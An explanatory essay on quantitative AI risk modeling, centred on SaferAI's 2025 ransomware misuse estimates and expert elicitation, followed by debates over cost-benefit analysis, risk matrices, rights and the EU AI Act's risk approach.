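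SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a detailed example in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cybercrime.

### From a scenario to a sum of money

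The modeller first chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI's starting lists allow about 560 combinations, which the researchers cut to nine by keeping attacks that are common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI. The nine range from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a national intelligence service stealing state secrets. The example they publish in full is a ransomware attack in which a gang of about ten experienced criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public web software, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands payment.

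The expected damage from such attacks is the product of four numbers:

$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{gangs} \times \text{attempts per gang} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The researchers first estimate these numbers for a world where attackers get no help from AI. To count the gangs, they assume that 700 groups of all sizes carry out ransomware attacks, then keep only those with the right size, targets and methods, which leaves about ten. For attempts, three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and they settled on 200. For the chance of success, they split the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. A gang has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply:

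$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.65 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.8 \approx 0.064$$

The 0.6 is the chance of getting into the network, the 0.5 is the chance of running malicious software there, and the final 0.8 is the chance of encrypting the files. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt, therefore cause about $102 million of damage annually.

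Next the researchers add AI. Nobody has measured how much a given model helps a gang at each step, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and choose five from each benchmark. For each task, they ask experts how likely a gang would be to get past a given step if it had full access to a model and that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. The answers convert a test score into a probability, and the modeller can reuse them when a new model scores higher.

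Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts for numbers. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first answers alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons in a workshop and answer again alone. The ransomware scenario has ten unknowns and five levels of AI ability, so each expert has to give 50 sets of answers.

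Finally, a computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each unknown from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Using one expert per round keeps a pessimist's answers together. The result is a distribution of yearly damage, which the modeller compares with the damage expected without AI.

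### Results of the cyber study

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had none. The largest proportional increase was for the amateur sending fraudulent emails. Estimates rose further for an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Models have improved greatly since October 2025, so these higher estimates probably reflect current risk better.

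Most of the underlying answers came from a language model. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they estimated only the ransomware scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered for the other eight scenarios in the role of five invented experts. The researchers also had the invented experts estimate the ransomware scenario, to compare them with the human experts. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by only 6% on average. The invented experts' estimates of amounts, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large.

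The invented experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario already cover a huge range.

| AI available to the gangs | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row the high estimate is about 200 times the low one, and the two rows overlap almost completely. The most likely figure for 2025 AI is nearly the same as the $102 million for no AI, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the $102 million is a simple product of best guesses. The researchers report an increase because they compare averages, which the high estimates pull up, rather than most likely values.

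In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, 2025 AI seemed to reduce the damage. The invented experts did expect unreliable tools to get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall came from the statistics. For amounts, the simulation uses a distribution with a mean of

$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

If the number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 40, the mean is 13.5. If an expert also says 10 but allows only 8 to 12, the mean is 10, so expected damage falls by about a quarter even though the best guess is the same. The invented experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, so their overconfidence appeared as a reduction in expected damage.

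The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and recommend using them to compare scenarios and set priorities. The figures for eight scenarios may not be reliable enough even for that, because they came from a language model and not a group of people, although one security expert checked the model's answers for implausible ones.

### Why use numbers at all

The best argument for this work is that other people can find its mistakes. Murray and colleagues note that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, because its author can call almost any increase significant. If the forecast is a tenfold rise and damage stays level, something in the model is wrong. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will attack so much more often that security firms should see the change in their own data.

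Researchers can check some estimates without waiting to see what happens. In the ransomware scenario, the ten gangs would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, which is reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. The researchers also tested a reviewer by sending a security expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly changed. He objected to all three. They tested only one person on one occasion, but they couldn't have run the test at all if the estimates had been words like "moderate" instead of numbers.

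Breaking the estimate into steps also shows how small gains compound, which is easy to miss when looking at each step alone. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the nine steps by a tenth of its value, the chance of completing the attack would rise from 6.4% to about 15%. Defenders can use the same arithmetic, since halving the chance of success at any one step halves the expected damage, and they can choose whichever step is cheapest to block. Errors compound too, so an expert whose estimates are a tenth too high at every step will get a total more than twice the correct one.

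### Where the estimates are weakest

Engineers can calculate how often an aircraft will fail from its design and tests of its parts, but they can't do the same for large AI models. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the uncertainty about AI to missing knowledge. There is little historical data, outsiders can't examine the models closely, and even developers have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour, because they train models instead of designing them part by part.

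Unlike mechanical parts, attackers also change their behaviour. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files, but it increasingly only steals them, so a model built around encryption goes out of date. The cyber study also leaves out defenders' responses. If companies read a forecast of more ransomware and fix their weakest defence, attacks may not rise, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or helped prevent them.

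If a test is flawed, every estimate based on its score will be flawed too. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a task can also alter the score. If testing misses an ability, the estimates for all nine scenarios will be too low, so modelling more scenarios will not average out the error.

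Scenarios also affect one another. In one of the nine, criminals steal passwords and sell them to other gangs, who may use them for ransomware. Adding the damage from the password theft and ransomware scenarios could count some of it twice, but treating them separately could miss the extra attacks that cheap passwords make possible. Within a scenario, the method ignores the likelihood that easier attacks will attract more gangs. The researchers had to define each scenario narrowly to estimate it, so they have no figure for total cyber risk, which someone deciding on a release would most like to know.

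Many of these faults make the estimates too low. Asking experts about average damage also makes them too low, because a few enormous attacks may do most of the harm. But the study also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI despite its safeguards, which makes the estimates too high. A decision-maker therefore can't correct the total by adjusting it in one direction.

The method also applies only to some kinds of harm. Murray and colleagues think it could extend to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they make no such claim for bias or lost jobs. Harms to rights are even harder to measure.

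### Risk matrices and false precision

Organisations that can't produce probabilities often use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Britain's National Risk Register uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. A matrix can be less accurate than a calculation, even though it seems more cautious.

Suppose a matrix labels any chance below 1% "unlikely" and any chance above it "likely", and labels any harm that kills between 1,000 and 100,000 people "severe". It would rank a 1.1% chance of 1,100 deaths (likely and severe) above a 0.9% chance of 90,000 deaths (unlikely and severe), even though the first has about 12 expected deaths and the second has 810.

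The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such reversals are a general problem. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than one in ten. It does worst when the likelier harms are the milder ones. Cox called it "worse than useless" in that situation because it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks often follow this pattern, since small frauds are frequent and catastrophes are very rare.

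Replacing the labels with scores from 1 to 5 and multiplying them doesn't help. A "4" for likelihood may mean a chance ten times as high as a "3", or only slightly higher, and the product doesn't show which. A range as wide as $8.8 million to $1.75 billion is awkward to publish, but it does show readers how uncertain the estimate is.

### When the experts' range includes both answers

A wide range of estimates matters most when the decision depends on which estimate is right. Suppose an AI system might help to cause a disaster that kills a million people. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year, and another at 1 in 100,000. Expected deaths are 1,000 a year by the first estimate and 10 by the second. If the system also saves 200 lives a year, the first estimate gives an expected net loss of 800 lives a year and the second a net gain of 190. Expected deaths equal lives saved when the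 chance of disaster is 1 in 5,000 a year.

Asking more experts may not settle whether to release the system. Five experts might give estimates spaced evenly between those two on a logarithmic scale, making their figures for expected deaths roughly 1,000, 316, 100, 32 and 10. The developer should withhold the system if it uses the average, 292, which is more than 200, but release it if it uses the median, 100. Both are reasonable ways to combine opinions. A simulation that picks experts at random, as SaferAI's does, in effect uses the average.

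The most worried expert accounts for more than two thirds of that average. If that person had declined the invitation, the average of the other four would be about 115, and the developer should release the system after all. This could realistically happen, since nine of the 43 people invited to the cyber study accepted.

People won't be able to learn the probability from experience in time, either. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 in 5,000, they would need about 15,000 years without one.

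Defenders of netting can fairly reply that anyone who withholds the system to save lives is acting as if the chance were above 1 in 5,000, even if they never write a number down. But the break-even figure is not evidence that the chance is that high.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, argues that people use the word "risk" for four different conditions. In *Keep It Complex* (2010), he separates them by how much is known about the possible outcomes and about their probabilities.

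| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities well founded** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities not well founded** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

A hospital that has checked 50,000 AI-written notes against recordings of the appointments faces risk in this narrow sense, because it knows which errors occur and how often, and can calculate with some confidence. The million-death disaster is a case of uncertainty, because the experts can describe the outcome but have no good basis for estimating its probability.

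Under ambiguity, people disagree about what the outcomes are or how to classify them. A developer might predict quite accurately how many hours people will spend talking to an AI companion, but some people will regard those hours as comfort for the lonely and others as time taken from friends. The analyst can't resolve whether to count the hours as a benefit or a harm by collecting more usage data.

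Ignorance covers outcomes that nobody has thought of. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. An analyst in 1930 would have left ozone loss off the list of possible harms, rather than listing it with too low a probability. In the net benefit formula, leaving out an effect is the same as giving it a value of zero.

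Stirling complains that advisers treat all four conditions as risk because politicians want a single answer. He plotted the results of 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental damage from different ways of producing energy. Individual studies gave fairly narrow ranges, but together their results spread so widely that a government could have found support for almost any ranking of the technologies. He wanted advisers to report what follows from each reasonable set of assumptions.

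Some statisticians reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty, since a person can always state the odds at which they would bet. A person can even use the record of earlier technologies to estimate the probability of "something bad that nobody has thought of". That estimate is better than assuming the probability is zero, but a developer can't use a single figure for all unknown effects to work out which safeguard would prevent them.

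### Bounds, margins and robust decisions

A supporter of calculation could accept all this and reply that bounds on the probability are sometimes enough for a good decision. In the million-death example, a system that saves more than 1,000 lives a year passes the test on every expert's estimate, and one that saves fewer than 10 fails on every estimate. Only the systems in between need further argument. But these bounds are just the most extreme of the experts' opinions. Touzet and colleagues looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They want research that could support such guarantees for AI, because current models are so opaque that strong guarantees are very hard to give.

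Safety margins allow for error by requiring the estimate to be well below the limit. The European Union's code of practice calls for a margin to cover abilities that appear after testing, abilities that testing missed and safeguards that fail. Companies often leave the margin out, according to Ziosi and colleagues. It's also hard to say how large it should be. In the ransomware scenario with 2025 AI, the high estimate is 17 times the most likely one, so a 17-fold margin would cover most of the simulated range. But it would also block many safe systems and still not allow for anything the model left out.

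The most promising reply is robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analyst tests each option against many possible futures, finds the conditions under which it fails, and looks for an option that does reasonably well in nearly all of those futures. RAND's study of driverless cars worked this way.

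Suppose the developer in the million-death example could also offer a restricted release, which saves only 120 lives a year but cuts the chance of disaster by 95%. The table shows net lives saved at each end of the experts' range, rounded to the nearest ten. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option for the same probability.

| Option | Chance of 1 in 100,000 | Chance of 1 in 1,000 | Largest regret |
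|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 190 | −800 | 870 |
| Restricted release | 120 | 70 | 70 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 190 |

Restricted release has a positive result at both ends of the range and the smallest possible regret, so the developer can choose it without deciding whether the expert who estimates 1,000 deaths or the one who estimates 10 is right.

The result still rests on assumptions. If the restrictions cut the chance by only 80%, restricted release would lose 80 lives a year at the higher probability. If another expert joined the group and put the chance at 1 in 100, restricted release could lose 380 lives a year, and no release would then have the smallest regret. So people who disagree about probabilities may end up disagreeing about which futures to include. Robust methods deal well with Stirling's uncertainty but not with ignorance, because a computer can try a million combinations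 of assumptions without trying one that the analysts didn't think of.

### Estimating the benefits

Calculating net benefit also requires an estimate of benefits, which analysts seldom work as hard to produce. Neither SaferAI paper includes one, although both begin by acknowledging that AI has large benefits. The best evidence comes from studies of single uses, such as the Swedish trial of breast screening. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. Less experienced workers gained most, and the most experienced gained little.

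Asking users how much AI helps them is much less reliable than measuring it. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks between them, and chose at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The 19% is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but the programmers' error is still a reason not to rely on what users report.

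Economists have also tried to estimate the total value of general-purpose models to users. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Multiplied by 12 months and about 82 million users, that is roughly $97 billion a year, most of which never appears in companies' revenue. Forecasts for the whole economy vary more. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs predicted that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. A year later, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over a decade. The two figures measure different things, and both are older than today's models, but a tenfold disagreement about benefits can change whether the net result is positive or negative, just as a tenfold disagreement about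 harms can.

The benefit of releasing a model is what it adds to the models people would otherwise use, not the value of AI as a whole. If a company withheld its new model, most of its customers would use an older one or a rival's, and would lose only the difference. A developer that counts only marginal risk, on the grounds that criminals could use other models anyway, has to count benefits in the same way. If another model would have saved most of the lives that its model helps to save, it can count only the rest.

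## Harms that may not be offset by benefits

Even if a developer knew exactly whom an AI system would help, whom it would harm and by how much, some people would refuse to subtract the harm from the benefit. The victims may never have agreed to the trade. There may be no common scale for what they lose and what others gain. Or the harm may violate a right, which many people think no amount of benefit to others can justify.

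### The Kaldor-Hicks test

Economists call a change that helps some people and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. Few deployments qualify, because nearly all harm someone. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, which a change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* (Feldman, 1998) recounts Kaldor's example of Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the landowners was "a political question" outside economics.

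Standard cost–benefit analysis applies this test, because a positive total means the gains would cover the losses. Suppose an AI translation service is worth $10 to each of 1,000 customers and costs each of 50 professional translators $100 in lost work. The customers gain $10,000 and the translators lose $5,000, so the net gain is $5,000. If every customer paid $5 into a fund for the translators, the translators would lose nothing and each customer would still be $5 better off. The service passes the test whether or not anyone sets up the fund.

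The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, calls such tests "either redundant or unconvincing". If the customers do pay the translators, nobody has lost and the test is unnecessary. If they don't, the fact that they could have paid doesn't make the translators any better off. Sen mentions the Narmada dam in India, which the government justified by cost–benefit analysis. The dam would bring water to many people but flood the homes of many others, and critics thought the compensation inadequate.

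Hicks hoped that if governments applied the test to every decision, the gains and losses would spread until almost everyone was better off. That is plausible when different people lose each time, but much less plausible for the translators if the next five AI systems also take their work.

The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a change increases the total amount of one good and reduces the total of another, the test can approve the change and then approve reversing it. Feldman notes that the problem disappears if relative prices stay the same. The flaw therefore matters little for one translation service, which would barely affect relative prices, but it could matter for an AI that transforms a whole economy.

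### Weights and payments

Someone who defends subtracting harms from benefits can respond to the translators' case by giving their losses more weight. If each dollar the translators lose counts three times, their $5,000 loss counts as $15,000, and the net gain of $5,000 becomes a net loss of $5,000. Any weight above two produces a net loss.

The usual reason for such weights is that a dollar matters more to a poorer person. The British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, the Green Book, assumes that the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income raised to the power 1.3. If the translators earn half as much as the customers, each dollar they lose counts about 2.5 times as much as a customer's dollar, and the service has a weighted net loss of about $2,300. If they earn the same, the weight is one and the service passes. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk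 Cost Benefit Analysis*, argues that ethical objections of this kind do not undermine the method. Elsewhere she proposes that analysts publish several versions with different ethical weights so that the public can choose between them.

Some economists prefer to leave the weights out. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that governments should choose the legal rule with the largest total net benefit and help poorer people through taxes, which can redistribute income with less waste. But income tax can't easily single out 50 translators, and they would get nothing unless a legislature acted. A developer usually has no control over taxes, though it could set up a compensation fund.

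The size of a loss also depends on how the analyst asks about it. People usually demand much more to give up something they have than they would pay to obtain it. Suppose each translator could pay at most $100 to keep the service off the market, but would want $300 to agree to its release. If the developer has the right to release the service, an analyst might use the first figure and find a net gain of $5,000. If the translators have the right to refuse, the second figure applies and gives a net loss of $5,000. The political scientist Steven Kelman pointed out in *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981) that the calculation therefore can't determine who should have the right, because its result depends on who already has it.

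The same magazine printed several responses to Kelman's article as *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981). In one, the economist Robert Solow answered that textbooks had long distinguished the two ways of measuring a loss. This is true, but the distinction does not tell the analyst which measure to use.

### Consent

Weights and payments work better for lost income than for deaths, because nobody can compensate the dead. A defender of netting can still argue that people would have agreed to the risk in advance. Suppose the medical model that saves 500 lives a year and causes 50 deaths serves a country of 10 million people, and no one is more likely than anyone else to be saved or killed by it. Releasing it lowers each person's yearly risk of dying by 45 in a million, so everyone has a good reason to accept it beforehand, even though 50 of them will die because of it each year.

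Suppose that criminals use the model to attack only members of a minority group of 100,000 people, who live far from the hospitals that use it. Each member's yearly risk rises by 1 in 2,000, and the group gets nothing in return. The model still prevents 450 more deaths than it causes, but the argument from advance agreement no longer works for the people harmed. Such a total leaves out what the philosopher John Rawls called the separateness of persons, meaning that one person's benefit does not make up for another's hardship.

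In *On the Role of Cost-Benefit Analysis in Environmental Law* (2005), Shi-Ling Hsu takes a position between the two camps, accepting a role for cost–benefit analysis but arguing that analysts cannot put a price on the injustice of "being chosen to bear physical harm" for an objectionable reason such as race. On this view, calculation is appropriate for the first version of the medical example but not the second.

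Requiring every affected person's consent would go too far, since one person could then block a vaccine. But a developer that knows who will be harmed can do more than give that harm extra weight in the calculation. It could pay for the minority's defences before release, or extend the hospital service to them. If saving a net 450 lives is a good reason to release the model, it is also a good reason to spend some of the proceeds on the people the model endangers.

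### Values without a common scale

Even when a harm falls on the people who benefit, and they agree to it, the analyst may have no common unit for measuring the harm and the benefit. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) separates two ideas that people often confuse. Two values are incommensurable if no scale measures both in the same units, while two options are incomparable if they can't be ranked even roughly. A person can be sure that a child's safety matters more than a beach holiday without being able to say how many times more. So an analyst who can't subtract the harm from the benefit may still be able to make a reasoned choice.

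Chang reports the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), that some values have no common unit because people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. If one unit measured the value of both a child and a holiday, losing the child would be like losing a very large number of holidays, but people do not grieve for a child in that way. Immanuel Kant similarly distinguished things that have a price from persons, who have dignity.

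Even if no single unit measures every value, a hospital can compare two screening tools by counting the cancers each one finds. The lack of a common unit becomes a problem when a calculation combines deaths, privacy and revenue, as it would for a general-purpose model.

Some philosophers argue that certain options are incomparable too. Their main argument is that a small improvement to one option may not settle which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better, yet most people would still find the choice open. So neither career seems better than the other, and they don't seem equal either. Others reply that "better" is vague, or, like Chang, that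 the careers are "on a par", which is a fourth way for options to compare.

A net benefit formula can't represent two options that are neither equal nor ranked, because it gives each option a number. If the numbers are equal, an extra dollar of benefit decides between the options. Sen thinks cost–benefit analysis doesn't need a complete ranking and only has to avoid any option that is worse than another available one. For example, Buridan's ass, the donkey in the story that starves because it can't rank two haystacks, should have eaten either one, because both were better than starving.

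Sen's approach would let an analyst use a range of exchange rates instead of one. Suppose a city is considering three versions of an AI system that reads residents' messages to detect people in danger.

| Version | Lives saved | People whose messages it reads |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10,000 |
| B | 80 | 1,000 |
| C | 70 | 5,000 |

The city can reject C because B saves more lives and exposes fewer people's messages. Moving from B to A saves 20 more lives and exposes the messages of 9,000 more people, or 450 people per life. If residents think that saving one life justifies reading the messages of between 100 and 1,000 people, the calculation doesn't rank A against B, and the city has to choose between them in some other way. If the range were 100 to 300, B would be the better choice at every rate, so residents wouldn't have to agree on an exact one.

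### What a price leaves out

Kelman doubted that analysts should look for such rates. People who take dangerous work for extra pay often have few other choices, or mind danger less than most, so a value of life based on their wages may be too low for everyone else. People may also want public decisions to reflect better values than their private choices do. Someone who smokes and drives too fast can sincerely want strict safety laws, just as a person with racial prejudices can support a law against discrimination.

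Putting a price on something can also change how people value it. Kelman compares cost–benefit analysis to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. For example, declaring that votes are not for sale protects their value, which would gradually weaken if people were constantly asked what they would sell theirs for. An AI company that published a dollar figure for each private conversation its system might leak could lead its staff to see leaks as a routine business expense. This psychological claim could be false, though, and a company that put no figure on leaks might ignore them completely.

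In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argued that governments should consider costs and benefits as a whole without converting them into dollars, take precautions against uncertain dangers, and treat poor people and future generations fairly. With Rachel Massey, they later examined whether cost–benefit analysis would have supported three decisions that most Americans now approve of: taking lead out of petrol, keeping dams out of the Grand Canyon, and protecting workers from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. They concluded that an analysis based on the information available at the time would probably have counted against all three.

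These cases are better evidence against calculating too early than against measuring harms and benefits on a common scale. In the early 1970s, researchers had not yet measured much of the damage that lead does to children. By 1985 they had, and the Environmental Protection Agency's cost–benefit analysis found that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead far exceeded the costs. This finding helped speed up the ban. Someone deciding whether to deploy a new AI system is usually closer to the situation in the early 1970s, when much of the harm had not been measured.

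### Does every decision set a price?

Defenders of calculation reply that people make trade-offs whether or not they write them down. If a regulator adopts a rule that costs $1 billion and saves 100 lives, it has in effect valued each life at $10 million or more. Kelman answered that in a cost–benefit analysis, the analyst sets the price of a life first and uses it to reach the decision. When a regulator deliberates without a price, someone else works out the $10 million afterwards, so the figure plays no part in the decision.

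Kelman is right about how the regulator reasoned, but people affected by the rule may care more about the result. Suppose the regulator also rejected a $100 million rule that would have saved another 100 lives. The money for the first rule could have paid for ten rules like the second, if there were that many, and saved 1,000 lives. However carefully the regulator deliberated, it has no good answer for the families of the 900 additional people it could have saved. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by moving money from expensive safety measures to cheaper ones. Heinzerling objected that many of the expensive measures on their list had never come into force, so there was less money to move than the estimate implied.

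This argument for consistency is strong, but it only compares lives with other lives. That requires counting how many lives each dollar saves, without putting a price on a life. The argument doesn't show how many lives would have to be saved to justify reading a city's messages, and people who believe in incommensurable values expect calculation to fail on questions like that.

Solow suggested that Kelman read "willingness to sacrifice" wherever economists write "willingness to pay". In his view, money is only a convenient way to record that people must give up some of one good thing to get more of another. Gerard Butters, John Calfee and Pauline Ippolito, three economists at the Federal Trade Commission, asked who would deliberate if officials stopped calculating. They feared that officials could hide favours to special interests by claiming that it is degrading to spell out trade-offs.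 A company's release committee could use the same claim to hide favours of its own.

*Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Adler and Posner, 1999) defends the method without relying on Kaldor and Hicks. Adler and Posner see cost–benefit analysis as a practical procedure for increasing people's overall well-being, which governments should use where it does so better than the alternatives. They would adjust it where money is a bad guide to well-being, for example because the people affected have very different incomes or lack information. This avoids claiming that money measures everything. But "Regulatory tool", a review of their later book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, observes that somebody then has to define well-being, and that the book makes only modest progress on who that should be.

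The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, adds that people often judge risks poorly without a calculation to correct them, because they fear vivid dangers and neglect dull ones. When a benefit can't be priced, he recommends working out how large it would have to be for the rule to break even. In 2010 the Department of Justice used this method for rules on wheelchair-accessible restrooms. It could not put a price on independence or on avoiding humiliation, but it calculated that, for one kind of restroom, the rule was worthwhile if users valued those things at a few cents or more per visit.

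Almost anyone can accept that conclusion without believing that dignity has a price. The method works because the break-even figure is so low. If it had been $400 per visit, the method would not have settled the officials' decision, and it would not settle whether to deploy an AI system that saves 20 lives by reading 9,000 people's messages.

### Can a calculation include rights?

In Kelman's hardest case for calculation, the police can't catch the people behind a wave of thefts in a city. They know that punishing somebody would deter others, so they invent a perfect case against an innocent man. Nobody will ever find out, and the victims of the prevented thefts would have suffered more than he will. If only suffering counts, the frame-up is justified. Most people think the police would be doing wrong, and they don't need better figures to reach that view.

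Sen would answer that the calculation is too narrow. An analyst can count the violation of a right as a bad consequence, in addition to any suffering it causes. This protects the innocent man, but only until there are enough thefts to outweigh the violation. Shrader-Frechette suggests giving a forbidden consequence a value of minus infinity, so that no benefit could make up for it.

If a violation has a value of minus infinity, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it scores minus infinity. If convicting an innocent person had that value, the formula would forbid any court system that might ever do so. If every option carries some chance of a violation, as withholding a useful AI system also might, they all score minus infinity and the formula can't rank them. An analyst therefore has to either choose a finite value, which a large enough benefit can outweigh, or use a separate rule to limit the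 probability of a violation.

Many people who believe in rights also think that rights can sometimes be overridden. Kelman says that the most convincing theories of rights do not treat them as absolute, and that people have to deliberate when rights or duties conflict. James DeLong, another of the critics, replied that the amounts gained and lost are then part of the moral question. Cutting pollution so that one person with asthma can stay in a city, when this eliminates 1,000 jobs, is a different choice from helping 1,000 such people when this eliminates one job. DeLong also complained that discussions of rights tend to leave out the people who bear the burden of providing them.

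DeLong's example works better for pollution, where the harm is a matter of degree, than for the frame-up, which most people would condemn whether it prevented ten thefts or a hundred. Some philosophers hold that no benefit below a certain threshold justifies violating a right, but that a benefit above it, perhaps preventing a nuclear war, could. A decision-maker who accepts that view still has to say where the threshold is.

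### Risk to rights in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. This resembles an engineering formula, but the harms it covers include damage to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as human dignity, free expression and a fair trial. In its study of the proposed law, the European Commission said that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

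The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, including most systems that infer workers' emotions and most live facial recognition by police in public places. It allows those it classes as high-risk, such as some systems for hiring staff or assisting judges, if their makers reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It does not restrict most other uses.

Several of the EU AI Act's bans have exceptions that depend on the purpose. An employer may not use emotion recognition to see which workers look bored, but may use it for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition to look for an abducted child, under strict conditions, but not to look for shoplifters. Both searches intrude equally on passers-by. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, take such exceptions as evidence that the Act balances harms against benefits even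 in bans that appear absolute.

In their account, the legislator first weighs the harm to people's rights against the system's purpose, to find the risk the system would pose if unregulated. The legislator then weighs that risk against the burden a rule would place on companies and regulators. The legislator should ban the system if the risk is so high that no lesser measure would be enough, and leave it unregulated if the burden of a rule would outweigh what it achieved.

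If they are correct, the Act does weigh benefits against harms, but mostly in advance and for whole categories of use. An employer can't escape the ban on emotion recognition by showing that its system would make staff unusually productive. American aviation rules work similarly.

Others think the Act requires too little balancing. Martin Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls risk-based regulation the right approach but criticises the Act for not properly comparing risks with benefits. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) objects that sorting systems by intended use can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the circumstances. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

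### Severity first

Gasiola and colleagues also ask how a regulator should combine probability and severity. Multiplying them gives a low score to a terrible harm that is very unlikely, and could put a banned use in the lowest category. They argue that the Act instead puts severity first, so a regulator identifies the systems that could gravely harm rights before considering how likely the harm is. The ban on live facial recognition, for instance, contains no test of probability. Once a system is on the high-risk list, a company can still argue that its particular use poses no significant risk.

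The reading fits much of the Act, but some parts less well. The ban on manipulative AI applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so what is illegal depends partly on likelihood. Looking at severity first can also miss harms that are small each time but happen constantly. Thousands of social media posts may seriously harm a teenager even if each one does very little, and a regulator who set aside mild harms at the start would never add them up.

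In a 2022 article on European data protection law, Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave treat fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what governments and companies may do. On that view, it is a mistake even to ask how much of a right a system takes away, just as it would be a mistake to ask what percentage of a fair trial a framed man received.

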